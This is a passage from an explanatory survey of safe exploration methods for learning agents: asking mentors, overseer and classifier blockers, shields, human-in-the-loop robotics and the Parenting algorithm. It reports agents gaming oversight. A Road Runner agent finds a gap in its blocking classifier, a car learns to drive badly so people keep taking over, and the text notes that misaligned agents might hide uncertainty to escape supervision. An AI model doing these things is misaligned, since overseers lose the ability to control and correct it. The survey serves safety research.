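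An agent can avoid regret by always asking, or avoid taking up the mentor's time by never asking, but it is hard to do both when no situation comes up twice. With finitely many states, as in Kosoy's result, an agent with enough time could ask once in every state. But a surgical robot never sees exactly the same patient again, so it has to judge whether an old answer applies to a new case.

### When advice carries over

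The guarantee relies on *local generalization*, an assumption also used in the work by Plaut, Zhu and Russell. It says that if the agent borrows the mentor's action from another situation, the added risk of catastrophe is at most L times the distance between the two situations. Here n numbers describe each situation, and the distances depend on those numbers.

For example, suppose the cleaning robot describes a floor by its wetness, from 0 (dry) to 1 (flooded), and L is 0.1. The mentor once told it to drive at a wetness of 0.20. If it also drives at 0.23, where the mentor would have waited, it adds at most 0.1 × 0.03, or 0.3 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. If it follows the same advice at 0.90, it could add up to 7 percentage points.

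Plaut and colleagues cite a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without assuming local generalization, even if the mentor follows a simple rule. An agent that asks few questions will sometimes guess the mentor's action wrongly, and without that assumption there is no limit on the harm one wrong guess can do.

One objection is that a small change in a situation can make it much more dangerous. A doctor might treat a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray as far more serious than a 3 mm one. Plaut and colleagues reply that the numbers can encode anything about a situation, not only its physical measurements, and that a good encoding would place these two spots far apart. This moves much of the difficulty into the encoding, because whoever builds it must already know that something changes at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues add that the agent never needs to see the encoding or know L, because it only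 has to measure how far its current situation is from certain earlier ones.

### How the agent decides

The agent contains a default program that learns to predict the mentor's choices. On each move:

1. The default program proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of advice for the nearest situation in which the mentor advised that same action.
3. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, or there is none, the agent asks, does what the mentor says and adds the answer to its record.
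4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for advice on a small random share of moves, so that the default program can learn from the answers. If the situation is familiar, the agent still takes its planned action, though a practical version could follow the advice.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the robot has recorded the mentor's advice to "drive" at a wetness of 0.20 and "wait" at 0.30. If the default program proposes driving at 0.28, the robot asks for help, because the nearest "drive" entry is 0.08 away, which is more than ε. The "wait" entry is only 0.02 away, but it is no evidence that driving is safe. If the program proposed driving at 0.23, the robot would drive without asking, because the "drive" entry is only 0.03 away.

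The default program may still be wrong at 0.23. But the agent acts on a proposal only if the mentor advised the same action in a situation within a distance of ε, so each mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times L × ε, and the rest of the proof is about keeping that product small.

### From predicting the mentor to surviving

The proof uses three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with a standard prediction problem, in which every round a program predicts the mentor's action and then receives the right answer.

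In the first reduction, the program asks in a random share of the rounds and learns only from those. If it asks in 1% of them, the bound on its expected number of mistakes grows about a hundredfold, for instance from 5 with every answer available to 500.

The second reduction adds the possibility of catastrophe, using the distance check. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on move t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T moves is then the product

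μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and the agent's regret compares its own product with what the mentor's actions would give in the same situations. Plaut and colleagues take logarithms of the two products. If the mentor's actions would give a 99% chance of survival and the agent's give 98%, the regret is ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01.

Ordinary guarantees that only make the average regret shrink are useless here. An earlier version of the work on avoiding catastrophe, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), considers an agent with a 1/√T risk of catastrophe on each of T moves. Over 10,000 moves, the risk is 1% per move and the chance of survival is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Over a million moves, the risk per move drops to 0.1%, but the chance of survival is even smaller. The *total* regret therefore has to go to zero as T grows. An agent built for a longer run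 uses a smaller threshold from its first move, so it takes less total risk than an agent built for a shorter one, although the risk doesn't disappear during the run.

### What the bounds allow

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Ignoring constant factors, they prove that

total added risk ≤ L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

number of questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

Here D is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets, and σ is small if situations can cluster in a few places. If an opponent can choose the situations freely, the 1/σ terms disappear, but d must be a stricter measure. A similar bound holds for the logarithmic regret if no action makes catastrophe certain.

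The VC dimension, d, measures how complicated the mentor's rule might be. It is the largest number of situations in which the mentor's possible rules allow every combination of two actions. If the mentor drives whenever the floor is drier than some cutoff, d is 1, because no cutoff would make the mentor wait on one floor and drive on a wetter one. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent sections, d is 10,000. The proof that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate uses rules whose complexity grows without limit, so it doesn't conflict with these bounds.

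The table shows how the bounds behave over 100 million moves, leaving out constants and logarithms and setting L, d and D to 1.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Threshold ε | Mistakes by the default program | Added risk (mistakes × ε) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 million |
| 10 | 0.19 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 43 million |

These figures are too optimistic. Including the logarithm would by itself multiply the added risk by about 18, to 0.18 in one dimension and more than 1 in the other two cases, where the bound would then rule nothing out. Even without the logarithm, an agent in ten dimensions would need about 10⁴⁴ moves to reduce the added risk to 0.01.

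At one move per second, 100 million moves take a little over three years. Throughout that time, a mentor in the one-dimensional case would answer a question every 100 seconds on average. Nearly all of these questions would be random checks, because covering a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.0001 takes only about 10,000 answers. The random checks continue at the same rate for the whole run, so the agent becomes self-sufficient only in the sense that one built for a longer run asks for help on a smaller share of its moves. An agent could lower its rate in stages by restarting with a longer horizon each time, a standard trick that Plaut and colleagues mention for agents that don't know T in advance.

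### From surviving to earning reward

The third reduction shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe under the conditions above also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no change to the algorithm. This is surprising because a robot that never moves may avoid every catastrophe and earn nothing.

An agent can do worse than its mentor by choosing worse actions in the situations it meets, or by getting into worse situations than the mentor would have reached. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into these two parts. To limit the second, they also apply local generalization to where actions lead, so that using advice from a nearby situation changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

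The agent never observes how dangerous its actions were, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as danger. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of danger that satisfies local generalization, including definitions under which standing still is catastrophic. This lets Plaut and colleagues choose definitions based on where each action is likely to lead. One bad move can reduce the reward by up to a point on every later move, so the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe. This bound is useful for the average reward per move only because the regret for catastrophe goes to zero.

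The final theorem bounds the total regret in reward, again ignoring constant factors, by

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

with the same bound on questions as before. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per move. Over 100 million moves, with the simplifications of the table, the agent could fall about a million points behind its mentor in one dimension, or 0.01 per move, and 43 million points behind in ten.

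In 2024, Plaut and colleagues posed the open problem of whether any algorithm could keep both regret and the number of questions growing more slowly than T in environments with traps and no resets. The final theorem shows that one can, given local generalization and a mentor whose rule is simple enough to learn. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states. The drawback is that the agent ignores reward and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has no incentive to outperform a mediocre mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent eventually can.

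### Dimensions, detectors and absent mentors

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because one of its steps takes too much computation. They also concede that with many dimensions the bounds are "only barely sublinear". For a picture of 100 by 100 grey pixels, encoded as 10,000 numbers, the bound would let the agent ask for help on 99.9% of 100 million moves. They trace the problem to the number of questions needed to cover a space with many dimensions, and expect starting the agent with recorded data to help a good deal. That seems right for ordinary situations, but recordings are less likely to include the unforeseen ones, where an agent most needs a mentor.

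The theorem also assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Building one remains an open problem, despite years of research under names like anomaly detection. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, an outline of his research plans, Plaut asks whether the usual detectors compute anything like a suitable distance. He also expects any assumption of smoothness to be hard to reconcile with near misses, because a car that misses another by a few centimetres is in almost the same situation as one that crashes.

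Plaut thinks one person could supervise many agents if the agents asked for help only when unsure. While an agent waits for an answer, he wants it to do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy. He writes that the framework fails if no mentor is available. Because he expects commercial pressure to lead companies to deploy agents even where nobody can supervise them, he also studies agents that have nobody to ask, such as the abstaining agent he designed with Liaw.

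Another objection is that an agent with bad aims might hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut agrees that it probably would. He intends for agents to ask for help as part of training, where an agent that is unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask. He doesn't offer this as a way to catch an agent that is already misaligned.

### A coin in the wrong place

Experiments on when to ask for help suggest that recognising unfamiliar situations is the hardest of these requirements to meet. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. This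 is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose that agent's next action. Trinh and colleagues ran each experiment on 1,000 levels and compared several rules for when to ask.

Five of the rules used the agent's own probabilities for its actions. One, for example, had the agent ask when its most likely action had an unusually low probability. All five did about equally well, and all beat never asking, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It seldom asked when it passed the coin, even though the coin's position was what had changed. In CoinRun, asking late wastes some time, but if pursuing the wrong goal were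 harmful, the agent would ask too late to prevent the harm.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what typical observations look like and flags those that differ. It did somewhat better on the agent's internal representation of the screen, but only slightly better on the raw image. Asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the five rules. The researchers suspect that random questions help because some of them come early in the level, before the agent has gone wrong.

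To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two decision programs directly on the test levels, which a real designer usually couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method. The program given the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of moves when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and asked on 6.1% of moves when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the mentor's help with a jump often led to the coin.

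Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably left out the coin. Running right had always been enough in training, so the agent had no need to notice the coin. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if an agent's encoding omits whatever has changed, a new and dangerous situation is almost zero distance from a familiar one, and the agent goes ahead without asking.

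### Comparing methods in nineteen environments

CoinRun might not be representative, so a broader comparison is useful. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 tasks with a simulated robot arm. The agent had mastered its training tasks without help and had never worked with the expert before the tests. On each move, a policy decided whether the agent or the expert would act. Each move by the expert incurred a penalty, which Danesh and colleagues varied from a fraction of the average reward per move up to the full amount. At the full amount, a policy that always chose the expert earned about zero.

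No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random with a well-chosen probability beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Rules based on the agent's action probabilities did better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

A designer without access to the test conditions also has to choose how readily the agent asks for help. Danesh and colleagues made this choice by rehearsing on the training tasks, with a deliberately weakened agent as the novice and the normal agent as its expert. Replacing the rehearsal with perfect knowledge of test performance helped little in most environments. Replacing the candidate rules for when to ask with policies trained on the test conditions helped substantially in 10 environments. The rules were therefore the main weakness, because a single threshold on a confidence score is too simple to identify when help is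 worthwhile.

The experts in these experiments were programs or hand-written rules, with none of a person's delays, moods or mistakes. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't set up a realistic rehearsal. Every attempt started afresh, so neither they nor Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of permanent errors. The agents in both studies also didn't learn from the expert's actions, whereas the agent in the theorem can ask less because it learns from the answers it gets.

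Plaut reports newer CoinRun results from a 2026 paper by Pavel Czempin and colleagues that was still under review. Here, the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. The baseline was to decide at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's top probability is low, and asking with a fixed probability on every move. Deep SVDD and another sophisticated detector didn't beat the baseline.

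The fixed-probability rule works because an agent still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. With a 1% chance of asking on each move, the agent would have called the mentor in 39% of levels by move 50 and in 95% by move 300. Plaut points out that the rule's success depends on the wrong goal being harmless, and suggests testing a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the player. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

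### Language models that can quit

Language models may have an advantage over the CoinRun agent, because their probabilities carry information about when they are wrong. Plaut and two co-authors tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for chat were badly calibrated, meaning that answers they gave with 90% probability weren't right 90% of the time. Still, answers with a higher probability were more often right, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models. This pattern is enough to decide when a model should ask for help. If a model gave every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, a designer could catch all its errors by having it ask whenever the probability was below 0.85.

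Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from working as an agent that uses software tools. In 2025, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues, including Plaut, tested 12 language models on 144 tool-using tasks from a benchmark called ToolEmu. The models had no expert to consult, so the researchers told them they could quit. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table shows the average change in each score compared with instructions that didn't mention quitting.

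| Added instructions | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The model may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The model must quit in listed cases, such as when it can't rule out harm | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Safety improved by 0.64 on average for the commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which was more than for open-weight models. Some of the commercial models also lost more helpfulness.

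Plaut infers that models already have some ability to recognise risky situations and that a few sentences of instruction can get them to use it. The experiment doesn't yet rule out a simpler explanation, that any reminder about safety makes a model more careful. He plans to test this with a safety reminder that doesn't mention quitting. Quitting is also worse than asking for help, because the task stays unfinished and the agent gets no answer to use next time. It is safe only if the agent can stop without causing harm, which may not be possible halfway through moving money between accounts or replacing a file.

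## Blocking dangerous actions by human intervention

An agent that asks for help or quits must notice for itself that something might go wrong. In other schemes, the learner explores freely while a teacher watches and vetoes any action that would do harm.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested human intervention in *Trial without Error* (2017). They wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, and they let its human overseer decide what counts as one. An action is catastrophic if the overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. An agent learning to drive may go too slowly, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian.

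### From a human overseer to a trained classifier

The scheme works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the overseer looks at it before it takes effect.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward.
3. The computer records every situation and proposed action, and whether the overseer blocked it.
4. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, learns from these records to imitate the overseer. Once it does well on records held back from its training, it replaces the person and keeps watching the agent from then on.

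The classifier is needed because a game-playing agent may train for 100 million steps, far more than a person could watch. Saunders and colleagues set a low threshold for blocking actions, accepting false alarms that slow learning in order to miss fewer catastrophes.

They tried the scheme on three Atari games. Nothing in these games does lasting harm, so the "catastrophes" were violations of a constraint they chose for each game. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours per game, with the game slowed down. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

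| Game | Forbidden outcome | Violations without oversight | Violations with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defences | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

Blocking did not slow the agents' learning. The Pong classifier also worked on agents with other designs, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

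The overseers could prevent all three outcomes at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up, so they didn't need to play well. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to block, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

### Why the blocker has to stay

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for violations but not blocked after the overseer left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. These agents committed far fewer violations than agents without oversight, but they never stopped committing them entirely.

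In Pong, the reason was that the agent forgot to avoid the forbidden zone. Once an agent avoids the zone, it stops receiving penalties for entering it, and further learning can overwrite what it learned from them. The researchers measured how often a blocked agent still tried to enter the zone after it had mastered the game.

| Agent | Attempts per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Normal | 12 |
| Always takes its top choice | 79 |
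| No longer learns | 3 |
| Always takes its top choice and no longer learns | 0 |

The normal agent's probability of choosing a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. So an agent that has behaved well for a long time may still need its blocker, at least while it keeps learning.

### An agent that finds the gaps

In Road Runner, an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of Level 1, where it earns points more easily than on Level 2. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The classifier presumably failed to block this because the position differed from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without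 oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the figure in the table, which still amounts to 100 deaths per million frames.

Blocking guarantees zero violations only if the blocker never misses. Suppose an agent attempts 12 violations per 1,000 episodes, as in Pong, and the blocker misses 1% of attempts at random. The chance of at least one violation is about 11% over 1,000 episodes and practically 100% over 100,000. A perfect test record would not rule out such a miss rate, since a blocker that stopped all 120 attempts in a test could still have a miss rate of 2.5%.

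The Road Runner result suggests that even this calculation is too optimistic. Misses aren't random if the agent gains from them, because once the agent finds a gap, it will keep using it.

### How many hours somebody has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

time = time per observation × observations per attempted violation × attempted violations needed

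In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a violation once every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples of attempted violations. Multiplying these gives 4.4 hours of human oversight.

After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a violation only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or nearly a year of eight-hour days. A more careful agent takes longer to supervise because the overseer has to wait longer for examples of what to block.

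A human must also oversee the agent for longer when dangers appear late in a task. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year, and conclude that their version of the scheme wouldn't scale to such games, let alone to richer environments.

One proposal is to use agents that seek out dangers early. Another is to call the overseer only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. This would save a lot of time, but it needs a detector that never overlooks a new danger, and the CoinRun experiments showed how hard it is to build one. The task must also be slow enough for a person to react, which researchers can arrange in a video game but not for a car in traffic.

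### Computing a blocker from a rule and a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues avoid the need for examples in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their blocker is a program called a *shield*, which they compute from a safety rule and a model of the environment before training starts. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

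The designer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For the cleaning robot, the rule could be

G ¬stairwell

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". Rules can also involve timing, for example that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

The model lists every cell in which the robot might end up after each move. It doesn't need probabilities or rewards. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the robot picks a move and the environment picks the worst outcome the model allows:

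1. It marks the stairwell as lost.
2. It marks any other cell as lost if every move from there could lead to a lost cell.
3. It repeats the second step until no more cells change.
4. The shield permits only moves that cannot lead to a lost cell.

If the floor is level, the shield blocks only four moves: right from the starting cell, and down from each of the three cells above the stairs. The robot can then make 5% of its moves at random indefinitely without falling, and can still learn the six-move route.

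If the model includes the slope missing from the earlier simulator, a robot leaving any of the three cells above the stairs might slide into the stairs. The program therefore marks these cells as lost, although a robot standing in one has not yet broken the rule. The shield blocks every move into these cells, so the robot has to take the eight-move detour.

| Floor in the model | Blocked moves | Shortest route left | Result if the real floor slopes |
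|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Right from the start; down from the three cells above the stairs | Six moves | A fall on about 3% of trips by this route |
| Sloping | Right from the start; any move into those three cells | Eight moves | No falls |

In the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield is guaranteed to enforce the rule only as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. A shield whose model assumes a level floor therefore satisfies the theorem even if the robot falls because the floor slopes.

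A model can also include too many possible outcomes, which makes the shield block too much. The shield ignores probabilities, so even a one in a billion chance of sliding would rule out the same three cells. At the two identical doors, an accurate model would have to include both possible worlds, and the shield would block both doors. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

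However, the model doesn't have to describe the whole task. In one of their examples, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank efficiently without being given the relation between energy use and water level. The shield doesn't need this relation either, only how fast water can flow in and out. The tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in up to two litres per second and must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

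Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simple driving task, a video game and the tank. The shielded agents followed their rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. In the driving task, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The models for the grid worlds were exact, so the grid-world results don't show how well a shield would work when something happens that its model doesn't predict.

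### Dangers that the overseer doesn't recognise

Cohen and colleagues compare blocking with their own proposal, in which a mentor does the exploring. They concede that blocking is better if the overseer can recognise risky actions as they arise. They liken it to keyhole surgery because it interferes as little as possible with an otherwise successful agent. But they believe that many complex environments allow dangerous sequences of actions that a mentor would not recognise as dangerous, yet would never carry out because they are complicated and unfamiliar.

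For example, suppose a household robot is learning to clean a bathroom. Its owner always uses a single product, and doesn't know that bleach gives off poisonous chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic limescale remover. The owner would never combine the two while acting as a mentor, but as an overseer might see nothing wrong with letting the robot pour in bleach and then add the limescale remover.

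An overseer can also block whatever looks unfamiliar. The owner could veto the second bottle without knowing any chemistry, because nobody in the house has ever used two products together. That would prevent the accident, but an overseer who vetoes everything new leaves the learner little to discover, and blocking loses its main advantage. A shield could be more selective if its model included the reaction between the two products, but whoever built the model would have to know about that reaction.

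The mentor's habits also protect the robot only while the mentor is acting. Mentee eventually acts on its own beliefs, and its guarantee does not rule out reaching for the second bottle. The argument is more convincing for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which would probably not be the first to cause such an accident. Blocking is still better when a danger is visible in time to stop it, as in the Atari games.

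### People at the controls of robots

On physical robots, the person usually takes the controls when the robot is about to make a mistake and hands them back afterwards. This prevents the mistake, as a veto would, and also gives the robot an example of what it should have done.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator corrects a robot arm with a 3D mouse. The robots learned tasks such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling shelves and installing a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. On nearly every task, the robot then succeeded in all 100 test trials. The share of time steps in which the operator intervened fell to zero during training.

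The corrections mattered greatly on some tasks. Robots given 200 recorded demonstrations but no corrections succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory card task and in none on the dashboard task. The researchers relied on demonstrations for two fast tasks, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip and flipping an object in a pan, because intervening was impractical.

These results are better evidence of fast learning than of safe exploration. Luo and colleagues measured success, speed and interventions, but did not count harmful contacts during training. A low-level controller designed to make random actions safe also provided part of the protection.

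### Crashes with a person watching

Zhenghao Peng, Bolei Zhou and colleagues counted crashes during training in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025). A person supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic and took over with a keyboard. Their method, PVP, uses no reward. It gives a value of +1 to each action the person took and −1 to the action the person overrode, and ordinary value learning spreads these values to other situations.

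The table compares PVP with a person driving alone and with three standard algorithms that learned without supervision. The last two columns give the results when each policy drove by itself.

| Driver or method | Steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Crashes per trip afterwards | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 97% |
| PVP, with a person | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86% |
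| TD3 | 1 million | 1,740 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC | 1 million | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| PPO | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 3.41 | 69% |

During training, PVP had less than a twentieth as many crashes as the safest unsupervised algorithm. But its crash rate per step was about the same as TD3's, so much of the improvement came from learning in one twenty-fifth of the steps. The person was in control for 37% of those steps. They could not have guaranteed zero violations, since they crashed 39 times when driving alone. After training, the PVP policy reached its destination more often than the unsupervised policies, but it crashed more often per trip than TD3 or SAC.

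Peng and colleagues also found that people became exhausted monitoring a car that kept jittering from random exploration, and had trouble reacting when it suddenly veered towards the side of the road. The researchers therefore removed the random moves. They still assume that the person stays attentive throughout training, which is hard when the job is mostly waiting.

Peng, Liu and Zhou adapted the method for physical robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). A four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor in less than 15 minutes of training, with only about seven minutes of human supervision. It then got past fixed obstacles in 17 of 20 trials and moving people in 18 of 20, and it passed all 20 emergency-stop tests. In the five failed trials it collided or got stuck, so it wasn't yet safe to leave alone among people.

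### Rescues that teach the wrong lesson

An intervention can also teach a learner the wrong thing. In a preliminary experiment with the simulated car, the researchers gave a reward of +1 for each step under human control. The car learned to drive badly all the time so that the person would keep taking over.

A similar problem can occur with an ordinary reward for finishing the task. Suppose the cleaning robot heads for the stairwell, and a person takes the controls and drives it to the charger. The robot still earns its twelve points for docking, so it may learn to value the move that made the rescue necessary. *ReF-HIL* (2026) notes that later human recovery can raise the estimated value of earlier mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating every step of a rescued attempt alike. Luo and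 colleagues advise operators against repeated long interventions that end in success, especially early in training. The Atari scheme penalised the agent whenever the overseer stepped in, which should largely prevent this problem.

People also intervene late or inconsistently. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during a one-second delay. *GAINS* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume reliable feedback, and tries to learn from imperfect interventions instead. Better learning algorithms can reduce the damage that imperfect feedback does to the policy, but they can't undo a collision that a late intervention failed to prevent.

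Recent work also tries to reduce the human labour. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises HIL-SERL for needing human intervention throughout training, and automates the interventions based on an analysis of when operators have to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control. Because this agent learns at the same time as the robot it supervises, a person still has to be available to step in when it misses something.

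## Parenting the learner until it can be left alone

A blocker can keep a robot out of trouble for years without preparing it to act unsupervised. *Parenting* tries to protect the learner and prepare it. A parent controls what the learner can run into and gives it more freedom as it improves, whereas a mentor acts for the learner and a blocker vetoes single actions. The cleaning robot's parent might board over the stairwell but leave a shallow step. The robot could tip over on the step a few times and get picked up. Once it had stopped driving over edges, the parent could remove the boards.

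### What a childhood has to teach

Cohen and colleagues end their paper by comparing the learner to a child. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child can recover from whatever goes wrong. As they put it, "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Meanwhile, the child should form beliefs accurate enough that, for the rest of her life, she never mistakes a deadly unknown for a harmless one. They suggest that the field may need more theory about "parenting" artificial agents.

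That demands a lot of the parenting period, because even a tiny chance of error each time adds up over a lifetime, as it does for the diner who tries a new dish every day. The zero-violation requirement still applies, but now it applies after the parents have left.

The child also has to learn about fatal injuries, such as a broken neck, from survivable ones, such as a broken arm. Like learning caution from food poisoning, this has limits. A child who falls from a low wall learns something about the danger of cliffs, but the fall doesn't teach the child anything about electric sockets.

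### The Parenting algorithm

Frye and Feige built their algorithm from four parts, each with a loose counterpart in family life.

*Guidance* corresponds to saying "no" to a toddler. When the agent asks for help, it proposes two actions, and the parent picks one, calls them equally good, or rejects both, in which case the agent must propose another pair. Before each move, if the agent has already asked f times with the same four cells around it, it asks again with probability pᶠ, so it always asks the first time. With p = 0.5, the chance drops to 50% after one question and 25% after two. With p = 0.99, it is still about 90% after ten.

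*Preferences* are like the comments parents make to an older child afterwards. The agent records short clips of its behaviour and later shows the parent two that start in the same situation. In one it took the action it rated best, and in the other it tried something else. The parent says which clip is better.

In *direct policy learning*, the agent learns to obey the parent by training its policy to predict which action the parent prefers. It does not infer a reward function. An agent that maximised an inferred reward would keep trying dangerous actions to see what reward they gave. Preferences can also leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose reaching a goal gains one point and irreversible damage loses one. A safe route of seven moves scores 1, and a destructive route of five moves scores 0. Subtracting a point per move changes none of the parent's preferences between clips of equal length,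 but it makes the destructive route score higher, at −5 against −6 for the safe route.

*Maturation* lets the agent grow beyond its parent's judgement of single moves. Once it chooses single moves well, it presents clips of two moves, then three, and so on. In a two-move clip, a new policy picks the first move and the policy it has already trained picks the second. The parent doesn't have to understand why the first move was good, because the clip shows what it led to. If the feedback is perfect and the environment has no randomness, the stage with clips of length T finds the action that achieves

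V_T(s) = max [r + V_{T−1}(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and V₀ is what the parent would earn from there. This is *value iteration*, a standard method of computing the best policy, and the agent looks one move further ahead at each stage.

### Five tests and a programmed parent

Frye and Feige tested the algorithm on five small grids, each designed around one safety problem. In the exploration test, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into water. The table gives averages over 1,000 training runs per method, up to the point where the agent had learned the best policy.

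| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Comparisons of clips afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Direct policy learning alone | 47 | None | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The second and fourth methods needed about the same number of answers from the parent. Getting those answers before the move instead of after it cut the deaths from 47 to less than one. The deaths didn't reach zero because the agent sometimes doesn't ask about surroundings it has asked about before.

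In the interruption test, one cell had a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button removed that cell. After 50 answers from the parent, the agent's preferred route avoided the button in all 100 runs. In another test, a shortcut incurred a penalty only while a supervisor was present. After 50 answers with the supervisor present, the agent never took the shortcut in 100 runs without one, but in four of those runs the change in its surroundings made it run into a wall.

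The test of maturation was a garden where the agent had to water plants that kept drying out. Stepping into a bucket made the whole garden look watered, but the parent would never prefer a clip in which the agent did that. The parent itself walked clockwise round the garden, which watered about two plants in ten moves. A conventional learner trained with the bucket removed watered more than five. The agent came close to that and clearly outperformed its parent, but only after the parent had answered 4,000 comparisons, 1,000 at each clip length from one to four.

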